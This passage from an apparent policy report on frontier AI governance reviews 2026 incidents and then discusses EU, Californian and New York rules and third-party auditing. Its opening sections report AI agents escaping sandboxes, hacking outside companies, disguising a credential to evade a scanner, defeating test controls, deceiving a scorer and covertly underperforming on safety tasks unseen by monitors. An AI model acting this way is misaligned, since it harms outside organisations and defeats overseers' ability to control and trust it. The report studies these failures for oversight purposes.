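OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar earlier behaviour by a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had given to a limited number of its own staff. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on the public site GitHub. In another, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner.

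OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed cases was an unjustified attempt to enter other employees' computing sessions. The attempt failed, but given what happened at Hugging Face, an agent moving into systems its task doesn't require deserves more concern than "low severity" suggests.

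This was still a sound way to turn findings into a decision, because OpenAI responded to real failures with a pause, new tests and a retest before restoring access. But OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to the cyber tests. It had concentrated on its own staff's use of coding agents and had also covered many training runs. OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July, the day it discovered the link to Hugging Face. It had seen no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access to that model several weeks earlier, but during those weeks agents in its test environment were defeating one control after another.

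The three warnings from that environment left plenty of time to act. Staff first saw the message board and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI then kept training the research model while both were available, so the delay may also have helped the model learn the behaviour. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach.

Large computer systems produce too many false alarms to stop a test for each one, but by 27 June staff had confirmed that the agents were using a shared service in ways nobody had intended. By 5 July they had evidence of an administrator-level break-in. Stopping the test then would have delayed a measurement, which is much less serious than delaying a product. OpenAI instead repaired the flaws it had found and resumed the test two days later, and the agents found other flaws within a day. As with ChatGPT agent, fixing the known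 flaws gave little indication of how many remained.

In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in its shorter account it says they "should have". Under its new rule, staff must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. The agents regained internet access about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face, so the rule would have left enough time to pause the activity before then, if a monitor had been running and had rated it as severe. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

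### Similar incidents at other developers

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at three other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by the security firm Irregular, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Google reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but it did so only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

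Anthropic's cases also came from misconfigured tests. A developer can prevent many such accidents by checking before each run that the test environment is closed. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents broke through isolation that the company had tested. A developer testing agents this capable also needs monitoring and a way to shut the test down.

If each of the three organisations in Anthropic's review corresponds to one run, the intrusion rate is about one in 47,000 runs. But runs without internet access could not have harmed anyone, so the rate among runs with access may be much higher. A small number of runs can't establish the rate precisely either. UK AISI had 122 runs with live internet access, and even if none of them had touched an outsider's system, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 2.4%.

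### What the GPT-6 Astra tests imply

In September 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect dangerous hacking work, were switched off for the tests. Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

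If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is 97% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's lower rate is therefore not reassuring, especially given its part in the breach. The reported rates alone don't show how many runs UK AISI carried out, but 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and three in 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol would round to the same figures. With samples that small, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

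The 29.2% does not mean that Astra attacks someone in nearly a third of customers' sessions. Most customers never give it a task like those in the test, and the released product has its filters on. Suppose a company gives Astra 10,000 tasks a year, 1% of them resemble the test, and the filters miss 5% of the resulting attacks. The company should then expect about 1.5 attacks a year:

*10,000 × 0.01 × 0.292 × 0.05 ≈ 1.5*

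Without filters there would be about 29. Apart from UK AISI's rate, these numbers are invented, and a deployer would need the real miss rate for attacks that nobody requested. A filter that reads only the user's request may miss these attacks, because the request is harmless. OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the dangerous answers in ExploitGym, which suggests they also check the model's output.

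A model that recognises a simulation may act in ways it would not with real systems, which would make the rate measured in simulation too high. But at Hugging Face many agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and continued, so a developer should not rely on a model behaving better with real systems.

The rate is most relevant to OpenAI's own tests and to anyone it allows to use the model with fewer filters. These are also the conditions closest to those of the July breach.

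### The Critical level and access to Astra

By 11 August OpenAI was restricting tests of Astra over security concerns, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and the version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

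The designation also affected work inside the company. OpenAI had already decided to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models whenever they use tools, including in everyday internal work, which addresses much of what its earlier decisions had left out. Restricting access mainly protects against people who want to misuse the model. It does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for someone with good intentions, so OpenAI relies on training and monitoring for that risk.

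A later finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on the monitors. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers had first noticed such problems, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors raised no alarm. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, a monitor that looks for stated intentions can miss underperformance when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

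### Pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the breach in July. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and to assess smaller training runs before resuming the largest.

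In September, a few weeks after OpenAI announced stronger isolation, another research model exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's own monitor detected the problem this time, whereas in July Hugging Face had noticed first. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

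The same article describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced afterwards to stop any research task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop producing answers until it works again, so an attack on it should halt the models rather than let them run without it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. Unlike in the GPT-4o review, the model's behaviour blocked the launch, even though its usefulness to customers was not in question. But falling short of what the company wanted is not a defined threshold. Without a failure rate for both models and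 a limit set in advance, customers cannot judge how much safer GPT-6.2 is, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision under more commercial pressure.

OpenAI has since called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Its own agent workloads now need an approved safety justification before they can run. Requiring safety cases for training would move the safety argument much closer to development, when safety engineers want it to begin. A safety case for training has to cover a model that does not exist yet, so the developer would have to argue from smaller runs and from how strong its containment is. The developer should show, for example, that an agent that takes over one service still cannot reach the internet, and that monitors cover every workload. The developer should also specify which results would stop the run, or it could rewrite the case to fit whatever happens.

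In December, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company had not had a new incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed that the law require risk assessments before training or internal use, which would cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

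### OpenAI as judge of its own tests

Even if all these facts are correct, the conclusions are open to doubt because OpenAI designed most of the tests, chose the standard and decided whether its models met it. OpenAI created the test that measured the hundredfold improvement after the breach, and described the results as preliminary. It also decided on its own that GPT-6.1 Astra strayed too far from its instructions and that GPT-6.2 Astra did not.

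The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was only a partial check. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done or its plans for repair. They could not query the research model, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. To get through the transcripts in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they warn that such AI analysts are often unreliable. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text.

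In its favour, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They state that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their revised account of the motive was also unflattering to the company, since it showed hundreds of agents working together to deceive a scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace the causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies will work.

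Hugging Face detected the attack from its own records and UK AISI measured Astra's unrequested attacks, so some of the findings don't rest on OpenAI's judgement alone. The decisions to resume training and release GPT-6.2 Astra have much less outside support. To check them, an outsider would need to run the same behavioural tests on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, with the filters on and off, and compare the results with a limit OpenAI set before seeing them.

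## What the rules require of developers

For models sold in the European Union, the law now lets a regulator demand the reasoning behind a launch decision, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra. California and New York have passed narrower laws that mostly require developers to publish their own rules and report serious incidents.

### The EU Code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 sets out, in general terms, the developer's duty to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, supplies a method. The independent experts who led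 the drafting assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies.

Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's legal duties in some other way. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

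### From a finding to a decision

CSET called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Its steps correspond to the five questions as follows:

| Step | What the developer has to do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Write scenarios for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk it finds | Who would cause the harm? |
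| Evaluate the model | Test its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | How often does a failure recur, and how far does the test match deployment? |
| Model the risk | Trace the routes by which the model could lead to harm | Who would cause it, and at what effort? |
| Estimate the risk | Give the probability and severity of harm | How often, and how much harm? |
| Accept or reject it | Compare the result with tiers set in advance, plus a safety margin | Who decides, and by what threshold? |
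| Document | Send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body | All five, since the regulator can check the answers |
| Monitor after release | Collect evidence from use and give outside evaluators access | How often does it recur, and did the test match deployment? |
| Report serious incidents | Notify the AI Office within two to 15 days | What harm followed? |

The developer must carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", but the chapter lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" only as an example of a method, alongside question sets, uplift studies and simulations. In practice a developer could hardly avoid red-teaming the model, because the evaluations must include "open-ended testing of the model" and the developer must test its safeguards "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Its testers must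 also be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the people who might misuse the model. An appendix calls for "frequent red-teaming", but this means attacks on the company's own networks and premises to find out whether someone could steal the model.

Estimating the risk is the weakest step. A developer may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range or a word such as "moderate", but the chapter gives no method for converting a finding such as seven universal jailbreaks into any of these. The developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full capability, but neither figure shows how many attacks would have succeeded without the model. The chapter doesn't explicitly require a comparison with a world without the model, so it only partly answers the fourth question, about added harm.

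The chapter is much firmer about when a developer may accept a risk. For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests missed something or people get around the safeguards. If the developer does not find the risks acceptable, it may not release the model or even continue developing it. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy in April 2025. But each developer chooses its own tiers and decides what "acceptable" means, so the required thresholds may be lenient.

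The chapter also suggests how to divide responsibility for decisions about risk. Executives such as the head of research or the head of product are responsible for the risks, and another executive who doesn't run those businesses monitors how they manage them. Under this arrangement, the people who doubted the GPT-4o update could have taken their concerns to someone outside the product team. It is less clear whether the Code covers sycophancy. Developers must consider risks to public mental health, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also flatter people.

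### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

A signatory "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk. The evaluators need enough time, and the European Commission considers 20 business days a suitable minimum in most cases. FAR.AI had 40 hours over two weeks to evaluate ChatGPT agent. Evaluators also need suitable access, which may include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio had that kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

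A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on capability tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also create no materially different risk scenario and have no *known* difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared.

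This exemption spares developers from repeating expensive tests for every small update, but the word "known" leaves a gap. If an update weakened a model's refusals without changing its capability scores, a developer who had not noticed could skip the outside test most likely to reveal the problem. A short adversarial test of the safeguards before each use of the exemption would close much of this gap.

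The other exemption applies when the developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since most people who can run large red-team exercises work for AI developers, such searches could often fail in specialised fields. The chapter does not specify how much stricter the decision should be.

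### Reports, reassessment and incidents

In the Model Report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how it ran and scored each test. A report that met these requirements would have answered many of the questions that OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent left open.

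The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can show a regulator whether the test made sense, but not whether its failure rate is right. If 1% of answers are harmful, there is about a 95% chance that a sample of five contains none:

*0.99^5 ≈ 0.95*

The AI Office can ask the developer for more information. It receives the report with no redactions except those required by national security law. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The chapter does not specifically require the developer to state the number of attempts behind a success rate or the errors of an automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues consider both essential for comparing results.

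The chapter's rules on reassessment are one of its strengths. A developer must update the report when the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools change materially, when customers start using it differently, or after a serious incident or near miss. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. These rules limit how long a developer can rely on a red-team finding, and few developers have set such limits voluntarily.

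The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or fundamental rights. The period is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due around 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended, because OpenAI took a week to discover its role.

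### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

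On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission had asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

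In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and, most relevant here, how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

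The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It was still gathering information in late November, and no fine or formal finding of a breach had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a case this complex. The companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the questions have improved anyone's assessments.

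The AI Office's capacity is a more lasting concern. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, while the chapter's lead drafters had supported a team of 200 to implement the Act. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups point out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

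It is also unclear whether the Act covers accidents during testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

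The Code requires developers to run lighter evaluations during development and to isolate a model so that it can't copy itself out, but it requires a full assessment only before release and after certain changes. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. If a court rejects the Commission's reading, the main EU rule on systemic risk would not have covered the most serious incident of 2026.

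Deployers have fewer duties for now. The chapter applies to models, not to products built on them, although developers must consider how customers are likely to use a model. A bank or hospital will face separate rules if its application counts as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Certain deployers will then have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system.

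### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them, uses third parties, and considers the results when deciding on a release. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law therefore requires the developer to have a method and describe it, but lets the developer decide almost all of what the method contains. The law also covers models used only inside the company, which matters after the events of July.

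Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk also counts. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could therefore be reportable in the EU as a serious cybersecurity breach but not in California.

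New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, follows the same approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike the EU Code, neither state's law prescribes how developers should get from a red-team finding to a launch decision.

The penalties also differ in size and in what they punish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. Fining developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. A developer that promises to retest repaired jailbreaks "as appropriate" is much harder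 to catch breaking its promise than one that promises to retest every repaired jailbreak before launch. The EU reduces this incentive by requiring a signatory's framework to be state of the art and allowing the AI Office to challenge it if it is not.

### How OpenAI translates the duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is its published framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It applies alongside the Preparedness Framework and covers smaller harms, those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so stronger safeguards still begin at about the same capability even though the new framework covers smaller harms.

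OpenAI moves from findings to a deployment decision in three stages. It first runs automated evaluations to see whether a model reaches performance levels set in advance. If the model might have crossed into a new tier, OpenAI considers further evidence, including expert red-teaming and third-party tests, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then decides whether the safeguards reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, and does not deploy the model if they don't. OpenAI sensibly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it does not specify which red-team results would change the tier or stop a launch, so an outsider could not predict its decision from the findings.

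Some of OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's:

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The developer must use them unless an exemption applies | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Harmful manipulation | Measurable tiers are compulsory | No tiers; the approach "remains exploratory" |
| Six-monthly update for top models | Compulsory, with exceptions | OpenAI will "determine whether to update" |
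| When no update is needed because little has changed | Capabilities, tendencies and tools are all unchanged | Capabilities have not "materially changed" |

The last row matters because an update can change a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. The GPT-4o update, for example, made the model more eager to please. Under OpenAI's wording, a change like that would not by itself rule out the exception.

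OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before it, because influence campaigns show up in patterns of use. That may be true, but the Code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside its four named categories, and manipulation is one of the four. The published text is a summary, and the full version, which the AI Office can read, may be firmer. The summary says only that OpenAI "may" invite outside testers, though in practice UK AISI and SecureBio have both tested its safeguards in depth. A future management could stop inviting them without departing from the published text.

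### How developers' frameworks score

OpenAI is not unusual in this. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria covered how developers identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the process.

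Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so developers could close much of the shortfall without new science. The gap between the combined best practices and the median developer was widest for governance, at 75% to 20%. For risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%, which suggests that even the leaders had not worked out how to do it.

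Developers scored especially poorly on red-teaming. Most scored close to zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red-teaming. They committed to testing for dangers already on a list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. There would be no threat model or threshold for assessing a finding outside the list. The median score for risk identification as a whole, which also includes risk modelling, was 16%. No developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

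These grades measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may test more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI also campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act, so a reader may want to check its published reasoning on individual criteria. The grades also predate OpenAI's new framework. Grading the text still makes sense for enforcement, because a regulator who fines a company for breaking its framework can enforce only what the framework contains.

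### Findings from outside the company

People with no contract with a developer also find flaws and need somewhere to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI lacks the reporting system that software security built over decades. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared body to pass reports on to everyone affected.

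A standard form that recorded the test conditions would give a risk assessor much of the information needed to answer the first two questions, and developers would not have to ask for missing details, as Anthropic did after the GAO exercise. The shared body matters because attacks on one model often work on others, as Gray Swan's contest showed. A report sent to only one developer would leave the other developers' customers exposed.

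The EU Code meets part of this demand. After release, developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. They also may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after learning of it, except in cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A blanket non-disclosure agreement like the one in OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent would be hard to reconcile with this limit if it bound those evaluators.

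However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing them, and the protection does not clearly extend to someone who finds a jailbreak independently. The AI Office has opened its own channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These let people report a problem but don't ensure that the developer's competitors hear about it.

### Cost, secrecy and legal exposure

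Testing a model for the four named risks would take 400 person-days if a separate outside team of five spent 20 business days on each. Developers object to the expense, but it is small for a company that trains frontier models. The four-week delay may be a bigger problem in a competitive market, though evaluators can start on a nearly finished version and retest whatever changes. The objection about expense is stronger for smaller firms. The Code lets them write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help, and the exemption for similarly safe models reduces repetition for all developers.

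Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a detailed account of a working jailbreak could help an attacker. Under the EU's approach, the regulator gets the details and the public gets a summary. This keeps the method secret, but it also withholds harmless facts that a deployer needs for its own assessment, such as the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. Developers could publish those facts without publishing any prompts.

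Companies also fear that a written finding will be used against them in court. If a company records that its model sometimes encourages delusions and launches it anyway, a lawyer for an injured user will want that record. Some US lawyers therefore advise companies to commission red-teaming through counsel, so that attorney-client privilege may keep the results confidential. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that provision does not bind American courts.

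Legal privilege can undermine safety. If test results go first to lawyers, who restrict them to protect the privilege, the engineers who could repair a flaw and the executives who must decide on the launch may see only a cautious summary. Privilege may also fail to keep the results confidential, because it protects communications made to obtain legal advice, not the underlying facts. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged for it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. The same argument could apply to tests that the EU Code requires developers to run, and the Code also requires developers to include the relevant results in the Model Report.

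A developer can still get confidential legal advice about what a finding means for its liability. It should keep that advice separate from the test record, because the people who repair the model and approve its release need to see the record. Keeping no record is also a legal risk. When 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's documents on sycophancy, the company's best defence might have been a dated note showing that someone had investigated the testers' doubts before the launch.

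## What auditors should examine, and with what powers

A developer's test record helps outsiders only if someone independent can read and verify it. Regulators have few staff for this work, and deployers seldom see more than a system card. In 2026 several lawmakers and companies turned to auditors, who would inspect AI developers much as accounting firms inspect company books.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information. GAO's covert test of four chatbots does not meet this definition because the investigators had only ordinary accounts.

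The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, but not a bank that builds on someone else's model, which would still need its own assessment. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Several of the researchers work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

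### Four levels of assurance

An audit that lasts three weeks cannot support the same conclusions as one that lasts three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
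| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
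| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Very little, apart from unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest that a company might count as a leader if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the best. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. The researchers thought that if heavy investment began soon, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027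 and AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-4 is meant for situations where a false claim would be disastrous, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

### Why auditors should look beyond released products

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine a well-behaved product and miss a riskier model elsewhere, such as the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Someone may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that seem harmless separately may be dangerous together, like the flaws that CAISI combined in ChatGPT agent. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but store the model carelessly.

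They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. Records of computer use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Release checklists, records of internal warnings and interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedure. An auditor with this access could have asked who resolved the testers' doubts before the GPT-4o update was launched.

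Developers have good reason to worry about showing outsiders this much, because an auditor who takes away a model's design or a working jailbreak creates a new risk. Companies already handle a similar problem in mergers, where a small team reads confidential files in a closed environment and stays out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. The environment must also hide the auditor's tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

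### One red-team finding at each level

Suppose testers find a jailbreak that gets dangerous biological instructions from a model in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer changes a filter, tries the same jailbreak 300 more times without success, and releases the model, claiming to have fixed the flaw. By the rule of three, the jailbreak could still work up to 1% of the time.

At AAL-1, the auditor could repeat the jailbreak, reword it and try it with the filter off. These tests would reveal an obviously failed repair. But the auditor would have to accept the developer's word that the tested version is the one customers use, and that the 300 attempts were the only ones.

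The number of attempts matters because of selective reporting. If the jailbreak still works 1% of the time, a batch of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. A developer that ran 20 such batches would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean batch to report:

*1 − (1 − 0.99^300)^20 ≈ 0.63*

An AAL-2 auditor could ask for the test logs, pick batches at random and see that most contained successes. The auditor could also rerun the developer's test, check statistically that the audited model is the released one, and interview the people who approved the launch. But if someone had deleted the failed batches, the auditor might not notice.

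At AAL-3, the auditor could try the jailbreak on every model the company runs, including those that only employees or contractors use. It could also watch the release decision as it happened. If an engineer later relaxed the filter, automated monitoring would detect the change, and the auditor's confirmation of the repair would lapse until someone rechecked the repair.

An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the developer might be lying. Tamper-evident logs would show whether anyone had deleted test results, and hardware inspections could reveal an undeclared copy of the model running without the filter.

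Greater access makes the 1% limit more trustworthy, but the auditor still needs a threat model and a threshold to judge whether 1% is acceptable.

### Compliance, retesting and judgement

"Audit" can refer to very different kinds of work. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) warns that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Auditors can do three separate tasks for red-team findings.

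*Checking compliance* means finding out whether the developer followed its own rules. If its framework requires staff to retest every repaired jailbreak, the 300 attempts satisfy the rule. An auditor can check this from documents and interviews, without access to the model.

*Retesting* means attacking the model again. The auditor may find that a reworded jailbreak works one time in ten, even though the developer followed every rule. The test conditions have to match the product. OpenAI's May 2026 advice on outside evaluations emphasises that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and computing budget the evaluator provides, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems.

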